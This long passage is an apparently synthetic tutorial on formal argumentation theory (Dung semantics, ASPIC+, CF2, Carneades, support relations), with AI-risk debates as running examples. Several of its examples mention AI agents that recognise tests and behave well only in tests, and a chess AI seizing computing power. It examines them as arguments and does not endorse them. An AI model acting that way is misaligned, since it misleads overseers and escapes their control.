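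Preferred semantics is only a partial repair for Chalmers's argument when the deadline passes without AI++ and nobody knows of an obstacle. It keeps the facts, whereas Reiter's logic had no extension, but it also gives up AI+, which seems wrong. The two defaults together imply AI++, which contradicts the facts, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that there is an obstacle to the first step. This produces an argument against AI+ that no sensible person would make, and the graph contains no reply to it.

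Dung also went in the other direction and expressed argumentation as a logic program. Apart from the list of attacks, the program has two lines:

- `accepted(X) :- not defeated(X).`
- `defeated(X) :- attacks(Y, X), accepted(Y).`

This is almost the same as Pollock's initial recursive rule, which could not settle the case of the two witnesses who contradict each other about rain. The choice of semantics determines how to handle that conflict. The well-founded semantics leaves both witnesses' claims undecided, while the stable semantics gives two solutions, with a different witness's claim accepted in each.

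### The dispute over Chalmers's amplification premise

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* maps Chalmers's argument, providing a small test of these ideas on a published dispute. The map's verdict changed as its author, identified only by the GitHub account knoxa, added replies. The map concentrates on what Chalmers calls the amplification premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, because most critics attack the argument there.

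The premise and four objections to it start on an equal footing. The objections are that AI+ systems may lack the motivation to build successors, returns may diminish, people may prevent the step, and resources may run out. Chalmers replies that an AI+ system may greatly value creating better systems, gains in intelligence should bring proportionate gains in design ability, preventive measures probably won't last, and resources will probably suffice. Together, these replies break the tie in favor of the premise.

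The "complexity brake", the objection that growing complexity slows progress, attacks only one of Chalmers's four replies, the proportionality reply, but this is enough to reverse the verdict on the premise. Chalmers could answer that the brake is just another argument from diminishing returns, which the proportionality reply already defeats. The two arguments would then attack each other, which would restore the tie.

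The reversal depends on a support relation that the chain of attacks leaves out. If the premise and the diminishing-returns objection attack each other, as they did at the start, then using the brake to defeat Chalmers's reply should only restore the tie between them. For the premise to fall outright, the brake must also remove the premise's support. That is a reasonable reading of Chalmers, whose case for the premise depends on the proportionality thesis, but it gives the thesis two roles, as a reply to the objection and as support for the premise, and an attack arrow can represent only the first.

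### Do people reinstate arguments?

Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* describes the rival semantics as different ways of handling reinstatement, in which an argument becomes acceptable again after its attackers are defeated. Researchers usually choose between semantics by intuition about examples or by testing them against general principles. A 2025 survey in the Journal of Applied Logics mentions a comparison of 11 semantics against 13 principles. Several experiments have instead examined how ordinary people judge arguments.

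Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, asked 20 people in public places in Dubai to rate the conclusions of six arguments on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". In one argument, the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. Participants then saw an attacker (someone changed the battery today, so it is working) and finally a defence that attacked the attacker (the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery). Average confidence in the original conclusion began at 5.9, fell to 4.0 after the attack, and rose to 5.2 after the defence. The defence reinstated the arguments only partly, whereas in Dung's theory a defended argument is accepted as if nobody had attacked it.

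A second study, with 47 participants, tested "floating" reinstatement, in which two arguments (the defenders) both attack the attacker but also attack each other. In an AI version, two forecasters would reject the bounded-goals argument for incompatible reasons. One says that trial-and-error training will dominate and will produce open-ended goals, while the other says that imitation of people will dominate and that people's goals are open-ended. Grounded semantics leaves every argument undecided because the forecasters' arguments attack each other. Preferred semantics has two extensions, one for each forecaster, and the bounded-goals argument fails in both, so a sceptical reasoner can reject it. Participants' confidence recovered about as much with two conflicting defenders as with one, which favours preferred semantics. It recovered whether or not they thought one of the defenders was better.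 However, Rahwan and colleagues note that most people to whom the philosopher John Horty showed such an example distrusted the conclusion. That distrust is reasonable in the AI version, since each forecaster gives a reason to think the other is wrong, and both may be wrong.

The incomplete recovery is robust. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first study online with 130 participants, of whom 103 finished. Ratings averaged 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after attack and defence. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that a first objection reminds people of others that nobody has answered. If so, showing all three arguments at once might have removed the effect, but a second group who saw them together gave an average rating of 5.12. A third group, who first read general statements of how such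 arguments could go wrong, gave higher ratings throughout, but their ratings still fell between the first stage and the last.

Another explanation is that participants had a different graph in mind. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the Dubai arguments to 27 students and 14 argumentation researchers in pilot studies. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way, and most participants thought the arguments attacked each other. If the garage argument and the new-battery argument attack each other, Dung's theory no longer requires anyone to accept that the car will halt, so one would expect a rating below the original.

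Cramer and Guillaume then wrote arguments whose attacks people mostly interpreted as intended. They gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg, who judged each argument on their own, discussed it in a group and judged it again. In simple reinstatement, most students accepted the defended argument. In floating reinstatement, the theories differ on two arguments. The students' judgments of these two matched the predictions of preferred semantics in 100% of cases about scientific publications, 97.5% about calculations, and 67.5% about news reports. The content of the news items probably affected the students' judgments. One item supported the claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and even in simple reinstatement only 40% accepted the defended argument when it came from the news.

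The pattern changed with larger graphs. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 students to look for treasure on an imaginary island where islanders accuse one another of being untrustworthy. The 12 graphs contained 60 arguments in all, and students could accept each argument, reject it or leave it undecided. Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of the answers and preferred semantics 68.4%. CF2, a semantics that differs from Dung's mainly in how it treats cycles, predicted the most, 75.5%, but its lead over grounded semantics was not statistically significant.

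Grounded semantics did well partly because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" whenever a case looked difficult would mostly agree with it. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent and found that 22 of the other 49 had followed grounded semantics or something close to it. For the remaining 27, CF2 semantics predicted 79.8% of answers, compared with 73.1% for grounded and 73.7% for preferred semantics.

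How people reason does not settle which semantics is correct. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason badly about probabilities and that nobody takes this to refute probability theory. The experiments are more useful for predicting how readers will interpret a published graph. Many will think an objection still weakens an argument after it has been answered, and some will give up on a complicated graph and call everything undecided. Rahwan and colleagues infer that a program that argues with people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. That is sound advice on persuasion, but an analyst of AI risk who followed it would leave out objections that a careful reader needs to check.

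### Odd cycles and self-attack

Suppose three laboratories each publish a safety report, and each report gives reasons to distrust the next laboratory's methods, with the third discrediting the first. No report can be in, because if the first were in, the second would be out, so the third would be in and the first would have to be out. There is no stable extension, and the grounded and preferred extensions are empty. Prakken notes that if an unrelated, unattacked argument is added, there is still no stable extension, but the grounded and preferred extensions contain the new argument.

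Dung argued that a missing stable extension does not have to mean the knowledge base contains a mistake, as some researchers had thought. He gave the example of a love triangle in which each person prefers the next to everyone else. No stable arrangement of marriages exists for those three, but the description of their feelings contains no error. He also showed that the "solutions" John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined for cooperative games are stable extensions of a graph of possible payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped every such game would have a solution, but twenty years later Lucas constructed a ten-person game that has none.

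The more awkward problem is that odd and even cycles lead to different verdicts on the arguments they attack. If a fourth laboratory joins the circle and all four reports attack a further claim, there are two preferred extensions, one with the first and third reports and one with the second and fourth. The claim fails in both, so a sceptical reasoner rejects it. With three laboratories, the same claim is undecided. It is hard to see why adding a laboratory should change the verdict.

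CF2 removes this difference. It divides the graph into clusters whose members can all reach one another along the arrows, and within each cluster it accepts any largest conflict-free set. With three laboratories, it accepts any single report, and since each report attacks the claim, the claim fails. In Cramer and Guillaume's 2018 study, 25 students judged a graph of this shape. On the two arguments where the theories differ, CF2 predicted 56% of the answers, while grounded and preferred semantics, which agree here, predicted 12%. These results come from a single set of arguments, and a third of the answers fitted no theory. In the later study, CF2 did worse than preferred semantics on one graph, which contained a cycle of six arguments.

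A single argument can also form a cycle by attacking itself. A critic might say that no argument about the future of AI deserves any credence. This is itself an argument about the future of AI, so it attacks itself as well as A to F. It can't be in because it attacks itself, and it isn't out because only an accepted argument could defeat it and it attacks every argument in the example. All the arguments are therefore undecided, and the grounded and preferred extensions are both empty. CF2 would disregard the critic's argument, because a self-attacking argument belongs to no conflict-free set. Under Dung's semantics, someone has to notice the problem and add a reply that the critic's claim doesn't cover, such as an argument about the reliability of forecasting in general.

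### One unanswered attack is enough

Dung's arrows have no weights, so an attack that succeeds at all succeeds completely, whether it comes from a strong experiment or a passing doubt. The running example shows how this can lead to a bad result. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that six models behaved worse in tests than in real use counts against E, so it can be added as argument G, with an arrow from G to E. In the resulting graph, F and G have no attackers. F defeats C, which restores B, and B defeats A. G defeats E, which leaves D with no surviving attackers. The grounded extension is {B, D, F, G}, which includes the conclusion that advanced agents will not seek power.

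A comparison of six models does not justify that conclusion. G makes E less worrying, but future agents may be better at recognising tests. In the graph, one can only leave out the arrow, which ignores the evidence, or include it, which dismisses E altogether. Grace's complaint that gaps weaken the basic case by an unknown amount is equally hard to express. One remedy is to let an attack fail when its target is stronger, and another is to replace acceptance with degrees of strength. Both need information that the bare graph does not contain.

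An argument is accepted only relative to the objections that someone has entered in the graph, and there may be many more that no one has entered. This is harmless as long as readers remember it. A group that lists twelve objections to its opponents' arguments and two to its own can get the verdict it wanted even if the calculation is correct.

### What a point leaves out

Drawing the graph by hand can introduce errors. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, discuss an example about three friends planning a hike. Tom wants to go because they have time. Ben says clouds mean rain, so they should cancel. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so it will stay dry and they can go. If the graph is drawn as a chain, Dan's argument attacks Tom's reply, Tom's reply attacks Ben's argument, and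 Ben's argument attacks the plan. Dan's argument then defeats Tom's reply, so Ben's argument survives and the hike is cancelled, even though Dan was arguing for it.

Advocates of support arrows used the example as evidence that Dung's framework is not expressive enough. Prakken and de Winter trace the problem to how the example was drawn as a graph. When they wrote down the friends' premises and rules and derived the attacks from them, the real conflict was between rain, sun and dry cloud, and Dan's argument no longer counted against the hike. Some preferred extensions include the hike and others include cancelling it, which is reasonable when nobody knows whether it will rain. They report a similar difficulty with a medical example in which "influenza is an option" attacks "the patient has a cold". They tried several readings of the two statements and found none that justified both the one-way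 attack and the probabilities assigned by the example's author.

The arrow from C to B in the running example is open to the same challenge. Commercial pressure for open-ended goals is a reason to doubt that many agents will have bounded goals. But someone confident that many agents will have bounded goals could treat that as a reason to doubt that the pressure will prevail. If B and C attack each other, the grounded extension of A to E shrinks from {A, C, E} to {E}, and the presumption that agents seek power is no longer accepted. Dung's definitions don't determine whether the arrow from B to C should be included.

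The AI map also involves a choice about what counts as a single argument. Its author treats Nick Bostrom's argument that superintelligence threatens humanity and a later restatement by the critics Müller and Cannon as the same argument, so their attack on the restatement also applies to the original. The author notes, however, that the restatement starts from the singularity, whereas Bostrom starts from a "singleton", a single all-powerful AI. It also omits Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. Bostrom's defenders might well reject the merger, but the finished graph shows both versions as one point.

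Prakken and de Winter still call abstraction indispensable because it lets researchers compare very different systems and prove results for whole classes of them, as Dung did for default logic and logic programming. It is also useful in disputes about AI, because two people who disagree about how to formalise "power" may still agree that the point about bounded goals is an objection to the incentive argument and that the liability law bears on the reply. Prakken and de Winter oppose drawing attack arrows directly from English text without an account of what the arguments contain.

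The first demand on a formalism, that adding F should remove A's conclusion but keep its premise that resources are useful, shows why such an account is needed. In the graph, A is a single point, which is out, so nothing distinguishes its premise, which B does not attack, from its inference, which B does. One could enter the premise as a separate argument with no attackers, and it would then be in. But the graph could not record that A depends on it, so if someone later refuted the premise, A would stand until someone drew a second arrow to A.

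## Structured argumentation: attacking premises, inferences and conclusions

Structured argumentation shows what is inside the arguments that Dung's graphs represent as points. An analyst writes down premises and rules of inference, a program assembles every argument they allow, and the contents of those arguments determine which ones attack which. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes ASPIC+ as perhaps the most comprehensive framework of this kind. ASPIC+ grew out of a European research project called ASPIC.

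### How ASPIC+ builds an argument

In Prakken's definition, the analyst supplies a language with negation, a set of rules, names for the defeasible rules, and a knowledge base. The strict rule p, q → r means that r always follows from p and q. The defeasible rule p, q ⇒ r means that r follows presumptively. The knowledge base contains axioms, which no argument may attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to attack. A single premise counts as an argument. Applying either rule to arguments for p and q produces an argument for r, and the earlier arguments are its subarguments.

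Each argument in the running example needs one ordinary premise and one defeasible rule. "Seek" stands for "advanced agents will seek power".

| | Ordinary premise | Named rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | resources: more resources help with almost any goal | a: resources ⇒ seek |
| B | bounded: many advanced agents will have bounded goals | b: bounded ⇒ ¬a |
| C | pressure: the market favours open-ended goals | c: pressure ⇒ ¬bounded |
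| D | training: developers train against the power-seeking they observe | d: training ⇒ ¬seek |
| E | gaming: agents that recognise tests behave well only in tests | e: gaming ⇒ ¬d |
| F | liability: the law will make long-term agents unprofitable | f: liability ⇒ ¬pressure |

The conclusion of B, ¬a, means that rule a does not apply. Rules have names so that an argument can refer to them.

An argument can attack another in three ways. It undermines the other if it concludes the negation of one of the other's ordinary premises. It rebuts the other if it concludes the negation of a conclusion that the other reaches by a defeasible rule. It undercuts the other if it concludes that one of the other's defeasible rules does not apply. So B undercuts A, A and D rebut each other, and C undermines B. An attack on a subargument is also an attack on every argument that contains it. Strict steps and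 their conclusions cannot themselves be attacked, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict step must also reject something it was derived from.

Dung's graph did not distinguish A's premise from its inference. In ASPIC+, the premise "resources" is itself an argument, and B attacks only the larger argument built on it. Once F is added, and provided that C and F outrank the bare premises they attack, the grounded extension contains "resources" and "training" but neither "seek" nor its negation. This meets the first requirement for a formalism, that it withdraw the conclusion but keep the premise. If someone later refutes the premise, A is defeated too, without anyone having to add a separate attack on A.

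*Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) points out that subarguments also represent some of the support that other frameworks show with arrows. In the map of Chalmers's argument, the proportionality thesis had to serve both as a reply to an objection and as support for the amplification premise. If the thesis is a subargument of the case for the premise, an attack on the thesis automatically attacks that case too.

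### Preferences and the tie between A and D

The analyst also supplies a preference ordering over arguments. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the subargument it targets is strictly preferred to the attacking argument. Attacks that succeed are called defeats, and Dung's semantics then applies to the graph of defeats.

An undercut succeeds whatever the preferences are. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, argue that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so a ranking that cancelled the undercut would contradict it. If B undercuts A, anyone who thinks B is mistaken must therefore argue against B's premise or conclusion, because saying that A is the stronger argument isn't enough.

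With only A to D in the framework, and C defeating B as before, A and D defeat each other, so the grounded extension contains neither conclusion. If the analyst ranks D above A, A's attack fails, D's succeeds, and the presumption is that agents will not seek power. The opposite ranking gives the opposite presumption. Either way, the program only returns the analyst's own judgement about whether training is a better guide than incentives, which is what the two sides dispute. Adding E makes "seek" follow under either ranking, because E undercuts D in both cases.

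An analyst can therefore run the program with each ranking that some party would defend, and report which conclusions hold under all of them. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies ASPIC+ frameworks with incomplete preferences. The ranking itself can also be argued about. In an example from Prakken, two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report a politician's illness. One appeals to privacy and the other to public significance. The first then argues that privacy takes priority in this case because the illness is unlikely to affect the politician's work. Ranking D over A needs a similar argument, perhaps based on how often training has removed a tendency rather than just hidden it.

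Analysts usually rank premises and rules and let the program derive the ranking of arguments. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules that two arguments use. The weakest-link principle compares all their defeasible rules and ordinary premises. Prakken suggests last-link for legal and other normative reasoning, and weakest-link for empirical reasoning, where doubt about an early step should weaken everything after it. Forecasts about AI are empirical, so on this view weakest-link suits them better. Suppose an analyst considers rule d stronger than rule a, but is less sure that developers train against power-seeking than that resources are useful. Then D wins under last-link, but the tie remains under weakest-link.

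Deriving the attacks also settles whether B attacks C, which Dung's definitions left open. C concludes that many agents will not have bounded goals, and the premise "bounded" is by itself an argument for the opposite, so it rebuts C. The one-way arrow in the original graph was thus an unstated preference for C. The last-link principle reverses this preference because it ranks an argument with no defeasible rules above any argument that has one, so the bare assertion of bounded goals defeats the argument from commercial pressure. Prakken mentions that a disputable premise can instead be written as a defeasible rule with nothing before the arrow (⇒ bounded), which the analyst can then rank below rule c.

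The same symmetry helps with G, the finding that six models behaved worse in tests than in real use. G defeated E outright in Dung's graph, but in ASPIC+ it attacks the premise "gaming", which rebuts G in return. If neither outranks the other, E and D are both undecided. With F included, there is still no presumption about power-seeking, which is about as strong a conclusion as a comparison of six models can justify.

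### When accepted conclusions do not fit together

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, showed that several published systems could accept conclusions that contradict the user's strict rules. In their example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not. The arguments for "John has a wife" and "John has no wife" defeat each other. But there is no argument for "not married" or "not a bachelor", so the grounded extension contains arguments that John is married and that he is a bachelor.

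They proposed three postulates that rule this out:

- **Closure:** anything that follows by strict rules from accepted conclusions is itself an accepted conclusion.
- **Direct consistency:** the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- **Indirect consistency:** no contradiction appears even after one adds everything that follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

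John's case satisfies direct consistency but violates the other two. An AI developer's program could fail in the same way. It might accept that a model is safe because the model passed its tests, accept that the model is hazardous because of a red-team report, and leave undecided whether the release rules allow its release. Someone who then applied those rules by hand to the program's output would reach a contradiction.

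The repair has two parts. The first is to add the transpositions of every strict rule. For a rule φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, these are the rules

φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁, ¬ψ, φᵢ₊₁, …, φₙ → ¬φᵢ.

The rule "married → has a wife" therefore comes with its contrapositive, "has no wife → not married". The late nights now support an argument that John is not married, and the ring supports an argument that he is not a bachelor. Grounded semantics then accepts neither status. Preferred semantics also needs the second part, which allows rebuttal only of conclusions drawn by a defeasible rule. Without this restriction, one preferred extension can still contain both "married" and "bachelor", because the argument for each attacks the argument against it. With it, there are two preferred extensions, one for each status. When preferences are added, Prakken also requires consistent axioms and a reasonable ordering, which means,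 among other things, that an argument's strength depends only on its fallible parts.

Restricted rebuttal can seem odd in a debate, where people freely contradict whatever their opponent concludes. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool that lets a user argue with a program in ordinary language. The tool uses ASPIC−, a variant without the restriction, and the paper cites an experiment in which this variant came closer to how people evaluate arguments. The drawback, according to Cramer and Friese (2026) in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, is that ASPIC− satisfies the three postulates only under grounded semantics, which the tool uses.

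Strict rules can also spread a conflict to unrelated matters. If they include all of classical logic, then "seek" from A and "¬seek" from D together imply any statement, including the denial of an uncontested claim about chip exports. Prakken shows that grounded semantics may then fail to accept the uncontested claim, which violates the requirement that a contradiction not affect unrelated beliefs. He and Diana Grooters prevent this by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and forbidding one strict step from directly following another.

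Cramer and Friese treat protection from such contamination as two further postulates. Their framework, which allows preferences and undercuts, satisfies all five under preferred semantics. Its graph records which arguments a strict rule has combined. If an accepted argument defeats the combined conclusion and all but one of the contributing arguments are accepted, the framework rejects the remaining one, unless it is stronger than one of the others.

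The running example has no strict rules, so it satisfies the original three postulates under any ordering. Li and Parsons, in *On argumentation with purely defeasible rules*, get the same result in general by turning every strict rule into a defeasible rule of the highest rank. Closure then holds trivially because no strict rules remain. This opens definitions to attack, which is a loss in mathematics but suits a debate in which people dispute what "power" and "intelligence" mean.

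### Assumption-based argumentation

In assumption-based argumentation, each assumption has a contrary, and one argument can attack another only by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other uses. The rules have no exceptions. To encode A, an analyst writes "if resources are useful and the incentive inference is sound here, agents will seek power" and makes the second condition an assumption. Its contrary follows if goals are bounded, or if agents will not seek power. B and D then both attack this assumption, so undercutting and rebutting differ only in the reason each gives.

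This gives a complete list of what each argument takes for granted. The clause resembles Chalmers's "absent defeaters", but the program withdraws it automatically once an undefeated argument establishes the contrary. Contraries can also be one-way. If "bounded" is an assumption and "the market favours open-ended goals" leads to its contrary, C attacks B but B does not attack C, and no ranking is needed.

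Writing such clauses in classical logic creates a further problem, because classical conditionals also allow inference from the negation of the conclusion to the negation of the premise. Prakken's example is the generalisation that men usually have no beard. In classical form, it implies that anyone with a beard is usually not a man, and adding a normality clause doesn't remove the problem. ASPIC+ and many assumption-based systems avoid it by using rules that allow inference only from premises to conclusion.

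### Dialectical trees in defeasible logic programming

Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari's defeasible logic programming answers a query by building a tree. The argument for the queried claim is the root, and each argument's defeaters are placed directly below it. The program marks the tree from the bottom up. An argument is undefeated if no undefeated argument is directly below it, and defeated otherwise. In the tree for A with all six arguments, one branch runs through B and C to F, and the other through D to E. F is undefeated, so C is defeated, B is undefeated and A is defeated. The tree also serves as the explanation, and it shows that D did not contribute to A's defeat, because E defeats D. Further conditions prevent circular debates, for example by forbidding either side to repeat an argument or contradict itself along a branch.

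The basic language has no names for rules, so the analyst has to write B as an exception inside A's rule, as in default logic. *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) leaves the system out of its survey because the system's rules do not rest on an underlying logic of the usual kind. The system handles the case of John correctly, but Caminada and Amgoud found a case that it gets wrong. Two chains of defeasible rules yield two claims each, and a strict rule makes the four claims together incompatible with a known fact. No two arguments conflict, so the program accepts all four claims. Long AI risk scenarios are exposed to this fault because any two steps may look compatible even when all the steps together are impossible.

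### Carneades and the burden of proof

Thomas Gordon, Prakken and Douglas Walton designed Carneades around the legal idea that the amount of proof a claim needs depends on the claim and on who makes it. Every statement has a proof standard. "Scintilla of evidence" requires one applicable argument in its favour. "Preponderance of the evidence" requires the strongest argument for it to outweigh the strongest against it. "Beyond reasonable doubt" requires a strong argument for it and no more than a weak one against it. Modgil and Prakken report that Carneades is formally a special case of ASPIC+ in which defeats never form a cycle. The proof standards are still useful because they make the policy on ties explicit.

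Suppose the standard is preponderance and A and D have equal weight. The table shows what each side can establish.

| Arguments present | Can critics show that agents will seek power? | Can developers show that they will not? |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | yes | no |
| A to D | no | no |
| A to F | no | no |
| A to D, and F | no | yes |

If a policy permits deployment unless critics prove their case, developers may deploy in the last three situations. If developers must prove theirs, they may deploy only in the last. The policies give different results in the second and third situations, where neither side proves its case. Lowering the standard of proof to a scintilla of evidence affects these two situations differently. Both sides meet it with arguments A to D, but neither does with all six, because neither has an applicable argument left.

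Carneades also assigns burdens within an argument. The proponent must support an ordinary premise if someone challenges it, whereas the opponent must establish an exception. Suppose nobody has any evidence about what goals advanced agents will have, and E has already defeated D. If bounded goals are an exception to A, critics have failed to establish the exception, so A establishes that agents will seek power. If open-ended goals are instead a premise of A, its defenders have failed to support the premise, so A does not establish that conclusion. Many exchanges about AI risk in which each side asks the other for evidence are disputes about which version of A is right. Neither logic nor evidence about AI can settle that alone, because the answer depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

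### Argument schemes and critical questions

So far, whoever encodes the debate has stipulated the rules. Walton's argument schemes offer a source of familiar rules. Each scheme pairs a common pattern of presumptive argument with critical questions that test it. Prakken treats a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to possible counterarguments.

The scheme for expert opinion has the form: E is an expert in a field, the claim belongs to that field, and E asserts the claim; therefore the claim is presumably true. As Müller and Cannon (2021) note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, a survey that Müller published with Nick Bostrom in 2016 gave AI of roughly human level a 50% probability of arriving by 2040–50. Someone who cites it as a reason to expect such AI by 2050 invites these questions:

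| Critical question | A counterargument it could lead to | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Are these people experts in the right field? | They know how to build AI systems, not how to forecast. | undermines |
| What exactly did they assert? | A 50% probability is not a prediction that it will happen. | undermines |
| Are they trustworthy? | Their funding depends on excitement about AI. | undercuts |
| Do other experts agree? | Another group of experts expects a different date. | rebuts |
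| Do they have evidence? | They answered from a general impression. | undercuts |

The second counterargument rules out this use of the survey, however good the experts are. The survey can still support a claim about probability, which is often enough for a policy argument.

Arguments from analogy also follow a scheme in which two cases are similar and something holds in one, so it presumably holds in the other. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's comparison of humanity facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". A critic can undercut the analogy by pointing to a relevant difference, such as that people can test an AI system in stages, whereas a bomb goes off only once. A defender can reuse argument E to reply that staged testing is less informative when the AI system recognises tests. A critic could also rebut the conclusion with a rival analogy, such as children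 learning to use a stove.

In ASPIC+, a critical question becomes an attack only when someone supplies an argument. Asking "Are these experts trustworthy?", for example, gives no reason to think that they aren't. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* considers the stricter policy of refusing to accept any claim with an unanswered question, but under that policy anyone can block any claim just by asking one. Carneades allows a compromise. If someone asks whether the experts said what is attributed to them, the proponent must find the quotation, but a question about their honesty has no effect without evidence.

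### Müller and Cannon's attack on an inference

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI with two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, of the human kind but greater, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

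*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* encodes this objection in the Argument Interchange Format, a common notation for sharing data between argument-mapping tools. The format has information nodes for statements, and separate nodes for applications of inference, conflict and preference. Both premises lead into an inference node, which leads to the conclusion about existential risk. The statement that the premises use different notions of intelligence leads into a conflict node, which points at the inference node. The attack is therefore an undercut, which doesn't dispute either premise or imply that superintelligent AI would be safe.

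In ASPIC+ this encoding works only if the inference is defeasible, because nothing can undercut a strict rule. If the original step was meant as a deduction, giving the two meanings different names stops the premises from matching the rule, so the program never builds the argument. An analyst who overlooks the ambiguity and uses one name for both meanings gets a valid argument, with no warning that it equivocates.

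The undercut is also only part of the objection. Müller and Cannon go on to ask whether a single meaning could serve in both premises, and then the attack moves:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis | Target of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| general, then instrumental | true | true | the inference |
| general in both | true | doubtful | the second premise |
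| instrumental in both | doubtful | true | the first premise |

They argue against the second row that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. They object to the third on the grounds that a chess program never takes account of anything beyond the board. The chess computer in a scenario they take from Steve Omohundro seizes computing power and electricity to play better, which requires it to consider the situation outside the game. They ask why a machine that can realise that killing its opponents would help it win could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

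They consider two repairs. One is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They reply that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified this relativism. The other is to hold that an AI system might see what is right but lack any motivation to do it. They say the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis, but would need a defence of the new premise.

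The weak point is the appeal to human reflection. People sometimes revise their goals, which shows that general intelligence permits revision, but the risk argument requires only that some superintelligent systems would keep dangerous goals. An agent that reflects on its goals may well judge them by the goals it already has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concludes that the standard argument survives. In the graph, this kind of reply attacks the statement that the premises require different notions of intelligence. If it succeeds, it reinstates the inference, though the singularity claim still needs its own defence. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they could be wrong somewhere and say that the risk is worth investigating given the stakes.

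It is also doubtful that the argument they attack is still Bostrom's. The reconstruction omits his all-powerful singleton and his thesis that agents with different goals would seek similar means. It also shortens the orthogonality thesis. As Müller and Cannon quote it, the thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any *final* goal. The reconstructed premise refers to "any goals", which blurs the distinction between an agent's final goals and the goals it pursues as means to them.

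The thesis about similar means matters most because Bostrom uses it to explain how a system with a narrow goal comes to threaten everyone. Müller and Cannon discuss it later in their paper and reply that a system able to see the value of such means already has the wider kind of intelligence. So the objection may also apply to Bostrom's own argument, but that needs a separate argument. The map skips this step by merging the inference nodes of the two versions. In ASPIC+, two inferences with different premises are different rules with different names, and an argument that one does not apply has no effect on the other.

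## Support relations and numerical strength

ASPIC+ represents support through subarguments, whereas many debate maps draw one kind of arrow for attacks and another for supports. A graph with both kinds of arrow is called a bipolar framework. It can represent both roles of the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's argument.

Support arrows are harder to interpret than attack arrows. In Dung's theory, an attack means that two arguments cannot both be accepted, and this condition is symmetric. A support arrow from a to b is a conditional, so its direction matters. The label "supports" could mean either that anyone who accepts a must accept b, or that nobody can accept b without accepting a.

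Defending an argument is also different from supporting it. In the running example, C helps A by defeating B, but C would do nothing for A if nobody had raised B. Cohen, Parsons and colleagues therefore do not count this kind of defence, called reinstatement, as support in *A characterization of types of support between structured arguments*. They also point out that a supporting argument need not make its target stronger. For example, one person may want to go hiking because the weather is good, and another because hiking is good exercise. The two arguments support each other in the sense that they share a conclusion, but either could stand alone.

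### Deductive, necessary and evidential support

*Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2013) compared three readings of a support arrow from a to b. Under deductive support, anyone who accepts a must also accept b. Under necessary support, anyone who accepts b must also accept a. Under evidential support, some arguments, called prima facie arguments, can stand alone. Any other argument needs a chain of support starting from a prima facie argument. Without one, it is not acceptable and its attacks do not count.

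The choice matters in a short extension of Chalmers's argument:

1. The complexity brake attacks the proportionality thesis.
2. The proportionality thesis supports the claim that AI+ will lead to AI++.
3. That claim attacks a forecast that governments will have decades to adapt once AI+ exists.

For deductive and necessary support, a program can replace the support arrows with extra attacks and then apply Dung's semantics. If the support is necessary, an attack on the supporting argument is also an attack on the argument it supports. The step to AI++ needs the thesis, so the brake, which attacks the thesis, also attacks the step. The step is then rejected and the forecast is accepted.

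If the support is deductive, the brake's attack on the thesis does not carry forward to the step, because the step may be true for other reasons. The thesis acquires the step's attack on the forecast, but the brake defeats the thesis. Nothing attacks the step, so the step is accepted and the forecast is rejected. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2020), in *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, give a graph with the same structure about whether to play tennis, and its outcome reverses in the same way.

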